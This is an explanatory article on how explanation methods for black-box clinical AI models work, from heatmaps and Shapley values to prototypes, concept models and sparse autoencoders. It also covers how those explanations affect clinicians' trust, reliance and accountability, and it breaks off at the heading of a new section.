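# Explaining black-box deep learning models in clinical decision support: effects on clinicians' trust and accountability

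## Black-box models, explanations, trust and accountability

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information or advice about a particular patient to help them make a diagnosis, decide who needs care first (triage) or choose a treatment. The systems of the 1970s followed rules that medical experts supplied. Many current ones use deep learning, in which a program adjusts millions of numbers until its outputs fit a large collection of past cases. The resulting model is called a black box because people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

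Developers have responded by attaching explanations to the advice, such as a heatmap over a scan or a sentence listing the main risk factors. They hope these explanations will help clinicians follow good advice and reject bad advice, and make it clearer who is accountable for mistakes, but explanations do not guarantee either benefit.

### Two systems at work

A doctor who suspects melanoma examines the mole through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Some digital dermatoscopes now include a deep learning model. One such model, FotoFinder's Moleanalyzer-Pro, gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and the manufacturer classes scores of 0.50 or more as suspicious. The doctor still decides whether to remove the mole and send it to a pathologist.

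*Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) compared the device's scores with pathologists' findings for 373 moles that doctors at two Australian clinics already considered suspicious. Of the 114 melanomas, 72 scored 0.50 or more, a sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) of 63.2%. American and European studies of the same device had reported sensitivities between 81.6% and 97.1%. Of the 259 lesions that were not melanoma, 120 also scored 0.50 or more. The Australian doctors obtained the scores only after the consultation, so these figures describe the device alone, not how doctors would act on its advice.

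The cut-off can be set lower to catch more cancers, but this also causes more false alarms. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, describe a study of another algorithm whose developers aimed to catch 95% of melanomas. The algorithm caught 96.8%, but it also flagged about six in ten of the other lesions. Sensitivity also depends on the type of image. In *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images*, it fell from 88.2% on dermatoscope images to 60.5% on ordinary close-up photographs.

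In *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the group that sells the tool, describe triage software in three American emergency departments. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, current medical problems and manner of arrival to estimate the probabilities that the patient will need intensive care or die in hospital, that they will need emergency surgery, and that they will be admitted. If either of the first two probabilities is high, the software recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. It sorts other patients into levels 3 to 5 by their probability of admission. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level with a written explanation, and may assign a different level. Patients at level 2 go to the front of the queue, while those at level 5 often go to a fast-track area without a bed.

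*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* describes a similar system that nine emergency departments in Shanghai have piloted. The system takes vital signs from the hospital's records, processes the patient's complaint as text and recommends one of four levels.

Models other than deep networks can also be opaque. *Artificial intelligence assisted acute patient journey* reports that an earlier triage model by Levin was a random forest. A random forest pools the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions. One tree is easy to read, but the pooled result of hundreds is about as hard to follow as a deep network.

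### From pixels to a score

To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A deep network passes this list through many layers of small calculations. Each calculation multiplies its inputs *x* by numbers called weights, *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and replaces any negative result with zero:

output = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

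Images are usually analysed with a convolutional network. Each calculation in its first layer covers only a small window, say three pixels by three with three colour values per pixel, and so needs 27 weights. The program applies the same 27 weights at every position in the image. If the weights are positive on the left of the window and negative on the right, the output is large where a bright area meets a dark one, which produces a map of edges. Each later layer does the same kind of calculation on the previous layer's maps, and the patterns that produce a large output become steadily more complicated. The last layer reduces everything to one number, *z*, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts *z* to a score between 0 and 1. A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.50 and a *z* of 2 gives 0.88.

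Training sets the weights automatically, starting from random values. The program scores a picture labelled with a known diagnosis and measures how far the score is from that label. It then calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. After many thousands of pictures, the weights fit whatever features happened to predict the label.

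Some manufacturers keep these weights secret, but the main difficulty is that the weights would be hard to interpret even if they were published. A weight of −0.037 in the twentieth layer, for example, multiplies a number that came out of thousands of earlier sums, and the product feeds into thousands of later ones. Whether it raises or lowers the final score depends on the rest of the picture and on all the other weights. A single weight need not correspond to a feature such as "irregular border" or "blue-white patch". A programmer could even reorder the units within a layer, along with their connections, and get a different list of weights that gives every picture exactly the same score. A doctor could use the list to recompute the score by hand, but this would only confirm the arithmetic, without giving a medical reason for the score.

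### Programs that could print their rules

Older systems could show how they reached their conclusions. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the early 1970s, advised on severe bacterial infections and their treatment. It held about 600 rules. One rule, in paraphrase, is that if the culture came from blood, the organism is a gram-negative rod and the patient has serious burns, then there is weak evidence (0.4 on a scale where 1 is certainty) that the organism is *Pseudomonas*. A doctor could ask the reason for a question or how the program had reached a conclusion, and it would print the relevant rules. The arithmetic for combining rules was also short. Two rules that pointed to the same organism with strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 combined to 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.9.

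MYCIN's developers expected this ability to win doctors over. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, argued that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, listed four purposes for explanations: exposing faults during development, assuring users that the reasoning is logical, persuading them that unexpected advice is appropriate, and teaching them. The third purpose deserves some suspicion because unexpected advice is sometimes wrong, and a persuasive explanation may then do harm.

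*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* pointed out that printed rules condense deeper models of disease but leave those models out. A doctor could see that burns counted as evidence for *Pseudomonas* but not why. Still, the rules the doctor saw were the ones that had produced the advice, whereas an explanation of a deep network's output is not automatically guaranteed to show how the network reached it.

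### What counts as an explanation

There are broadly two ways to get an explanation from a modern system. One is post hoc, where a separate method produces the explanation after the model has given its output, without changing the model. The other is to build an interpretable model, so that people can follow its actual steps, or at least the concepts it uses. MYCIN was fully interpretable. A more recent, partly interpretable example is the network that Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound. It compares parts of the new scan with parts of scans from its training data and can display the closest matches.

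An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what drove the model's output. Its plausibility is how convincing it seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Faithful and plausible explanations differ most clearly when a model has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing. Suppose that doctors tend to lay a ruler beside the moles that worry them. Rulers will then appear more often in photographs of melanomas, and the network may learn to give high scores to images that contain them. A faithful heatmap would highlight the ruler, and the doctor would rightly discard the score as absurd. But if an unfaithful heatmap highlighted the mole's ragged edge, the explanation would look medically sound and the doctor would have no reason to suspect a problem.

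Clinicians can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, because checking whether it is faithful to the model requires tests on the model itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments showing that users given long written explanations tend to believe those that sound plausible without closely checking their accuracy or logic. Pham and colleagues write that a heatmap of a skin image may reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant feature, but cannot prove that a result rests on a valid clinical reason. They also cite a review of 37 studies that applied explanation methods to skin cancer images, only three of which examined how the explanations affected people's performance or confidence.

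### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude: the clinician's belief that the system will help, in a situation where it might not. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, namely how far the system's advice changes what the clinician decides. Nicolson and colleagues measure it with a ratio called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

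Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, where zero means no change and one means full adoption. For example, a sonographer who first estimates a pregnancy at 30 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 26, and settles on 27 has a weight of advice of 3/4.

Trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often people followed its recommendations (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18% of the variation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, give a reason to expect such gaps: a person may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or may trust it highly because it tends to agree with them. Clinicians' survey reports that explanations raise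 their trust are therefore weak evidence about their decisions.

The usual goal is appropriate reliance rather than more reliance, because the AI's advice is sometimes wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) uses a common definition of appropriate reliance, agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, and reports that explanations had rarely achieved it. For estimates on a scale, where there is no clear cutoff between right and wrong, Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's estimate with the clinician's own first estimate. Moving towards the model's estimate is appropriate if it was closer to the truth than the clinician's, and inappropriate otherwise.

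### One hundred diagnoses

A hypothetical example illustrates these measures. A doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses, such as whether a lesion is melanoma, and then sees the AI's answers. They agree on 70 cases and disagree on 30. Because each case has only two possible answers, either the doctor or the AI must be right in every disagreement. The AI is right in 20 and the doctor in 10. The doctor then makes final decisions, first without explanations and then with them, in an otherwise identical set of cases.

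| The 30 disagreements | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor follows it (appropriate reliance) | 12 | 18 |
| AI right, doctor keeps own answer (under-reliance) | 8 | 2 |
| AI wrong, doctor keeps own answer (appropriate reliance) | 8 | 4 |
| AI wrong, doctor follows it (over-reliance) | 2 | 6 |
| Correct final answers | 20 | 22 |

Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement, and over-reliance means following advice that is worse. A common cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

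The explanations improved accuracy, the usual measure. If the doctor and the AI were both right in 60 of their 70 agreements, accuracy over all 100 cases rises from 80% to 82%. But the doctor also became worse at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, the doctor followed 60% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, a gap of 40 percentage points. With explanations, the doctor followed 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, so the gap shrank to 30 points and the number of times the doctor followed wrong advice tripled. The explanations mainly made the doctor more compliant, which raises accuracy when the AI is right more often than the doctor. This change shows only in the separate rates for right and wrong advice, because the total for appropriate reliance in two-way disagreements always equals the number of correct answers.

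A net gain in correct diagnoses can still be bad for patients, because some errors harm them more than others. The explanations corrected six wrong decisions but made four correct ones wrong, a net gain of two. If the six were harmless moles that are no longer removed and the four were melanomas that are now left in place, patients are worse off on balance.

The other reason is that the gain from explanations depends on where the system is used. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Explanations add 0.3 correct answers for each of these cases and remove 0.4 for each of the others, so the net gain per disagreement is 0.3*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.7*p* − 0.4. This is positive only if *p* exceeds 4/7, about 57%. In a clinic where the AI is right in 10 of the 30 disagreements, explanations would reduce the number of correct answers from a doctor with the same habits from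 22 to 17. The difference between the Australian and European results for Moleanalyzer-Pro suggests that a model's accuracy could realistically fall from one place to another.

Experiments have found similar patterns, though mostly outside medicine. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people took up correct advice more often when explanations showed examples than when they listed features. However, people shown examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people given no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with the help of an AI system that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see whether the two sources agreed. Seeing agreement made them follow the advice more, although the researchers had set it to be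 right 75% of the time in either case.

Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. When Nicolson and colleagues added explanations to the model's estimates of fetal age, the average error of ten clinicians fell from 15.7 to 14.3 days, a change that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten did worse with the explanations than without them.

Researchers can measure over-reliance only if they know what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, so most experiments ask for a decision first. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure, and 20 recruited novices rather than people with relevant expertise. A nurse who sees the recommended triage level within seconds may never form a separate first judgement, in which case nobody can tell whether the advice changed the decision.

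### Four kinds of accountability

Consider one of the four decisions that the explanations spoiled. The doctor thought the mole was a melanoma, the AI classed it as harmless, a convincing heatmap accompanied the score, and the doctor left the mole alone. Accountability is the duty to answer for such a decision. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, separates four kinds:

- Legal liability concerns who must compensate the patient under the law of the place, usually once harm has occurred.
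- Professional duty falls on the clinician. Colleagues or a licensing body may ask whether the doctor examined the mole competently, checked the advice and recorded the reasons for the decision.
- Institutional governance covers what the hospital or clinic owed: choosing a suitable tool, testing it on local patients, training staff and watching for errors.
- Regulatory oversight is the work of the public authorities that decide which products a manufacturer may sell, for what use and on what evidence.

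Other writers divide responsibility somewhat differently. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* treats the vendor's duties as a separate category and observes that people frequently conflate the categories. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* adds an ethical responsibility to be open with patients and colleagues about the use of AI. Clinicians are often unsure who is responsible. Those interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* could not say whether the clinician, the hospital, the developer or the regulator would be held accountable for harm.

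The distinction matters because a system can meet one requirement but not another. For example, a regulator may have approved a device that the clinic never tested on its own patients. Agyei uses "accountability vacuum" to mean responsibilities that nobody has clearly assigned or put into practice, not an absence of law.

Explanations matter more for some of the four than for others. A hospital can monitor a tool's error rate without any explanation, by comparing scores with later diagnoses. An explanation is more useful to a court or licensing body investigating a single case, because a saved heatmap records what the doctor saw at the time. But the heatmap is good evidence of why the AI classed the mole as harmless only if it was faithful to the model's computation.

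## How the main explanation methods work

A heatmap, a bar chart of risk factors and a paragraph of reasons are calculated in quite different ways, and what a clinician can learn from each depends on the method. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes post hoc methods as approximating which regions or features influenced a prediction. Most explanations in dermatology research are post hoc. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2022 review of 29 studies on explaining AI for dermatoscope images, 27 of which used post hoc methods.

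### Heatmaps

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most common ways to draw a heatmap. It works from the small pattern maps, typically several hundred of them, in a network's last convolutional layer. For every cell of every map, Grad-CAM calculates a gradient, which is how much the network's final number *z* would rise for each unit of increase in that cell, judging from a very small increase. The average of the gradients over all *N* cells of map *k* becomes that map's weight, αₖ. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

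αₖ = (1/*N*) × (sum over all cells of ∂*z*/∂*A*ₖ)

heatmap = max(0, α₁*A*₁ + α₂*A*₂ + … )

Suppose a network has only two maps, each two cells by two:

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| Gradients for map 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| Gradients for map 2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
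| 0.5 × map 1 − 0.2 × map 2 | 2.0 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.6 | |
| Heatmap | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | |

The program stretches this small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it, so the doctor sees a red patch over the top left of the mole, fading towards the bottom left. The stretching also gives the patch its smooth edges. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. A heatmap this coarse cannot pick out a thin line or a single dot.

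The method needs no retraining, and its maps look much like those made by covering one patch of the image at a time and rescoring it, which takes far more computation. Some older methods that coloured individual pixels gave sharper pictures, but they produced nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

Two steps in the calculation discard information. Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals because those areas probably belong to another category, such as the dog in a heatmap for "cat". In a heatmap for melanoma, evidence against melanoma therefore looks the same as skin that had no effect on the score. In the example, the right side of the image lowered the score, but the doctor sees a blank there. Averaging the gradients can also remove a whole feature map. If its gradients are +1 in half the cells and −1 in the other half, its weight is zero and it adds nothing to the heatmap,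 however much it affected the score.

Even a perfectly accurate heatmap would show only where the important region is. Chanda and colleagues give the example of a system that diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of the lesion. A dermatologist who finds a genuine sign of melanoma there will assume that the system used it, but cannot know. If the region also contains a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, the heatmap cannot show which of them the system used.

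Location is even less informative on microscope slides, where the relevant pattern may cover most of the tissue. Programs for reading slides usually cut the image into thousands of tiles and calculate an attention weight for each, which determines how much the tile counts towards the result. Unlike a Grad-CAM heatmap, a map of these weights shows numbers that the model used. But Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues (2026) point out in *SCALE* that the evidence for a negative result may be spread over the entire slide, and a map that highlights the whole slide does not explain the result.

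### Dividing a risk score among its causes

For models that use a list of facts about the patient, the usual explanation is a bar chart showing how many points each fact added to or took off the risk. The difficulty is that the effect of one fact often depends on the others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a method called SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The contribution of feature *i*, its Shapley value, is

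φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of features, *S* is any set of features that excludes *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The term *f*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known, and the sum is over every possible *S*. This is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, recording how much the predicted risk changes when feature *i* is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

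A hypothetical model predicts the risk of melanoma from two features, the patient's age and a feature of the lesion. The predicted risk is 10% with neither feature known, 14% with age alone, 30% with the lesion feature alone and 50% with both.

| Order | Points added by age | Points added by lesion feature |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 14 − 10 = 4 | 50 − 14 = 36 |
| Lesion feature first | 50 − 30 = 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
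| Average (Shapley value) | 12 | 28 |

The doctor sees a bar of 12 points for age and one of 28 for the lesion feature, which together account for the rise of 40 points from 10% to 50%. Alone, age adds 4 points and the lesion feature adds 20. The other 16 arise only because the patient has both. SHAP gives half of those 16 to each feature, so the chart would look the same if the features did not interact and simply added 12 and 28. If the lesion feature were absent, the model's risk estimate would fall by 36 points, from 50% to 14%, though a doctor might read the second bar as meaning it would fall by 28.

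Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties: they add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature matters more. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it doesn't settle what "not knowing" a feature means. Most models cannot run without a value for every feature, so the program substitutes values from other patients and averages the results. The contributions therefore depend on who those patients are. In a simple linear model, an age of 70 contributes nothing if the average age of the comparison group is 70, even if age has a large weight.

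The calculation is also slow, because 20 features already form more than a million sets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly in general. The usual approximations save time by assuming that features are independent. This assumption is often false for medical data, so the program may score impossible patients, such as one with a newborn's heart rate and an adult's weight.

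LIME, an older method, approximates how the model behaves close to one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explain an image by dividing it into patches of similar pixels and greying out random selections of them. The model scores each altered copy. LIME then fits a simple formula to these scores, made up of a constant plus a number of points for each visible patch, and gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. The user sees the few patches with the most points or, for a patient's record, a short list of findings. In the paper's example of a flu diagnosis, sneezing and headache count in favour and the absence of fatigue counts against.

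LIME and SHAP both produce a list of points, but the points can differ. Suppose LIME works from the same four risks as above. It gives full weight to the patient's actual data, half weight to each case with one feature missing, and one-third weight to the case with both missing. The best-fitting formula is then 4 + 14 for age + 30 for the lesion feature. Age gets 14 points instead of 12, and the total is 48% instead of the model's 50%. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights makes the same procedure return Shapley values. LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so its points need not add up to the model's output.

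Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of patches can reveal this, since the tint is everywhere. The same would be true of a medical model that responds to the overall exposure of an X-ray. Because LIME chooses patches at random, running it again on the same case can also give a different explanation, a problem that *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

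### Similar cases and prototypes

Doctors often reason from earlier cases, and retrieval systems imitate this by finding past images that resemble the new one. A network converts every image in an archive to a list of numbers called an embedding. *REMEMBER* (2025), a system for brain scans, compares the new scan's embedding *u* with each stored embedding *v* by their cosine similarity:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙ) / (length of *u* × length of *v*)

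The value is 1 when the two lists are exactly proportional. The system returns the closest matches with their labels, such as the type of dementia. *EndoFinder* (2025) applies the same idea to polyps that doctors find during a colonoscopy. Archived cases may come with reports and known outcomes, so a radiologist can also look up how earlier patients fared, as *Content-based 3D Image Retrieval and a ColBERT-inspired Re-ranking for Tumor Flagging* (2025) notes.

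Cosine similarity does not show in what respect two images are alike. *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography* (2025) tested retrieval with a large model for CT scans. The average precision of the top three matches was 0.932 for finding scans of the same organ but only 0.595 for finding similar lesions, so about four in ten lesion matches were wrong. A doctor who sees three retrieved liver scans may take them as evidence about a tumour, although the network may have matched them on little more than the organ they show.

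Retrieval also usually runs separately from the classifier, so removing it would not change the score. In the experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the tool showed only similar images with the same label as the AI's prediction, so when the AI wrongly predicted melanoma, the user saw only melanomas. Showing the nearest images regardless of diagnosis would at least let a doctor notice if half of them were harmless.

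Prototype models build the comparison into the prediction. In the network of Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, convolutional layers reduce the image to a grid of seven cells by seven, each with its own list of numbers. The network compares each cell with a set of learned prototypes, and the squared distance *d*² between the two lists gives a similarity score, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

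similarity = log((*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε))

For each prototype, the network uses only the best-matching cell. During training, the program replaces every prototype with the nearest patch from a real training image of the same class, so the picture on the screen corresponds to the numbers the network uses.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the method on birds. In a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the best match to a prototype of that species' head scored 3.954, while the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The last layer multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds the results for each species. At the start of training, the weight is 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With these weights and only these two prototypes, the clay-coloured sparrow would get 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 and the Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53. The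 full network had ten prototypes for each of 200 species, so a user who looks at the top few matches sees only part of the sum.

*This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons researchers consider these models interpretable: the final step is a simple weighted sum, it uses only the prototypes, and the prototypes represent real parts of the training data. However, the models measure distance between lists of numbers that nobody can read. When Nicolson and colleagues' model matches part of a scan to part of a 30-week fetus, the sonographer can see both patches but not whether they matched because of the skull's shape or the image's brightness. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) addresses this problem by adding a method that explains the prototypes themselves.

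### Named clinical signs

Concept models show their evidence in medical terms. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained one to grade knee arthritis from X-rays. The first part of the network estimates ten signs that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second part calculates the grade from those ten estimates alone, which is why Koh and colleagues call the middle layer a bottleneck.

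A radiologist can therefore correct the model as well as read it. If the "bone spur" is a flaw in the image, the radiologist can set that sign to zero and see the new grade. *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) describes a hypothetical knee with bone spurs and a narrow joint space, which a model grades as 2. Removing the bone spurs leaves the grade unchanged, while removing the narrow joint space lowers it to 1. Koh and colleagues stress that such an edit changes a value inside the model, and that the result does not show whether treating the bone spur would help the patient.

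Chanda and colleagues built a system that diagnoses melanoma if its network detects at least two signs from a fixed list, such as white lines, grey patterns, or black dots at the edge of the lesion. The system names the signs it detects and outlines each one on the image, so the doctor can check them by eye. If it reports only two signs and the doctor can see that one is not there, the diagnosis no longer follows from the rule. The outlines deserve less confidence than the list because they come from Grad-CAM.

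These two medical examples show little sign of the trade-off between accuracy and transparency that Borra and colleagues describe. On the knee X-rays, the typical error of the best concept models was 0.418 grades, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. Chanda and colleagues' system had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 81%, against 80% for a similar network without the signs. But when Koh and colleagues applied the method to photographs of birds, the best concept model misidentified the species in 19.9% of them, against 17.5% for the ordinary network. Knees and moles may be favourable cases because doctors had already worked out which signs matter.

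The main drawback is the expert labour required. Chanda and colleagues needed 14 dermatologists to mark the signs on 3,611 images. Experts also disagree about what they see. The Gleason system grades prostate cancer by the shape and arrangement of its glands. The model in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* learned from labels that preserved disagreements between pathologists, according to *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026).

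A concept model also remains partly a black box, because the radiologist can follow the step from "bone spur" to the grade but not the step from pixels to "bone spur". Koh and colleagues advise measuring how accurately the model detects each sign, and add that a model that relies on shortcuts can look accurate if the set of test images is skewed.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. For a risk score, one sentence can be enough. In the invented example, the model's risk estimate would have been 14% without the lesion feature. For an image, a program has to generate the altered version. Nicolson and colleagues caution that these programs offer limited guarantees that the result will be plausible and clinically meaningful.

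Qin and colleagues built such a program for cancer slides, which are too large to redraw in one go. It works in four steps:

1. The model's attention weights identify the tiles that matter most to the current prediction.
2. The program shifts the numbers that represent each of these tiles towards a tissue pattern typical of the other diagnosis.
3. An image generator redraws the tiles from the altered numbers and blends them into the slide.
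4. The original model scores the edited slide.

A pathologist who compares the two versions can see, for example, that the regular glands of a normal colon have become crowded and misshapen and that the cancer score has risen. Unlike a heatmap, the comparison shows what kind of change the model responds to.

The amount of editing needed also gives some idea of how sensitive the model is. Qin and colleagues tested nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides. In the change from normal colon to cancer, the model's probability for the new diagnosis approached 1 after the program had edited about 6% of the tiles. In one change between grades of prostate cancer, editing about 1% raised it above 0.9. To change a head and neck tumour from negative to positive for human papillomavirus, the program had to edit half the tiles to raise the probability above 0.5, and editing every tile raised it only to about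 0.7. Six pathologists, who did not know which method had produced each image, preferred these images to those of rival methods in 91.7% of comparisons.

The last step is the most valuable because it measures the model's response directly. But each edit changes many features at once, including gland shape, cell nuclei and colour, so the pathologist cannot tell which change altered the score. A different edit might also have altered it. Qin and colleagues state that their counterfactuals describe the model's predictions, not cause and effect in the disease.

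### Written rationales

Language models can produce explanations that look like a colleague's notes. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, one network classified a photograph of the skin, and GPT-4V, a separate model that accepts images and text, wrote an explanation for the result. Because GPT-4V worked from the classifier's output, its explanation could describe the skin and give reasons for the label, but could not show how the classifier had reached that label.

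This means that wrong labels also come with supporting explanations. In one case, the classifier labelled a photograph of an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. The explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, colour and border, which are textbook signs of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented signs. More often they cited ambiguous signs that were only partly present, an error that is harder for readers to catch.

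Some newer systems use a single model for both the diagnosis and the explanation. The explanation no longer comes from a separate program, but it is still not a record of how the model computed the diagnosis. If the model writes the diagnosis first, the reasons come too late to have influenced it. Reasons written first become part of the input for the diagnosis, but the image and the rest of the prompt can still affect the diagnosis in ways not included in the explanation.

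### Features inside medical models

Researchers have recently begun searching for readable features inside foundation models, which are large networks that others adapt to many tasks. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. In the simplest version, from *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* (2025), training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

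(difference between the original numbers and their reconstruction)² + λ × (sum of the entries in the long list)

The first term keeps the information, and the second pushes most entries to zero, with a strength λ that the developers choose. They hope each remaining entry, or feature, will stand for one recognisable thing. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers look at the images that activate it most strongly.

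Reported success depends heavily on which features the researchers test. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) analysed two foundation models using 909,873 CT and MRI images. For one model, ten features recovered 87.8% of its performance at recognising anatomy. They also had a language model describe the 100 most coherent features of each foundation model. A second run of the language model picked the right description out of five for 83 features of one foundation model and 70 of the other. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tested nearly all of the 16,384 features they found in MAIRA-2, a model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. Only 288 (1.8%) had descriptions that reliably predicted when the feature would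 be active, and 46% did no better than chance.

Naming a feature is more useful if there is evidence that the model depends on that feature. Zafeiriou and colleagues matched 69 of 2,048 features from prostate slides to structures that pathologists recognise. Deleting the features for a given cancer pattern removed 49% to 98% of the model's predictions of that pattern, more than deleting any of 20 random sets of equally active features. Bouzid and colleagues strengthened or weakened chosen features in MAIRA-2. Sometimes this changed the model's report as they intended, but in other cases it changed unrelated parts or had no effect.

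Other projects extend the technique. *Glyph* (2026) combines features from images, reports and laboratory values into one list for each patient. *PSF-Med* (2026) uses features to investigate why a medical model's answers change when someone rewords the question.

These features are not yet a clinical explanation. Most have no name, and in Zafeiriou and colleagues' system the other 1,979 also feed into the grade. Zafeiriou and colleagues also cite research showing that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts can find different features. Wesp and colleagues used only scans of normal anatomy, and relied on a language model for judgements they would eventually want from experts. According to *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, the first explanation methods mainly helped developers check and debug their models. For now, checking and debugging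 is also the most realistic use of internal features.

### The methods compared

| What the clinician sees | Is it part of the model's computation? | What it cannot tell the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | Grad-CAM: no, a separate calculation produces it afterwards. Attention map: yes | What it was about the bright region that mattered |
| Points for each risk factor (SHAP, LIME) | No, a separate program tries out altered inputs | How the factors combined, or how far the risk would fall without one of them |
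| Similar past images | Usually not | In what respect the images are alike |
| Matching prototypes | Yes | Why the model treats two patches as similar |
| Named clinical signs | Yes, but outlines from Grad-CAM are not | How the model got from the pixels to the sign |
| Counterfactual image | No, although the same model scores the edited image | Which of the changes moved the score, or whether a different edit would have worked |
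| Written rationale | No, if it comes after the prediction. Partly, if the same model writes it first | Whether the stated reasons influenced the diagnosis |
| Named internal features | Only if the model makes its prediction from them | What the unnamed features contributed |

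## Whether doctors need explanations: the arguments

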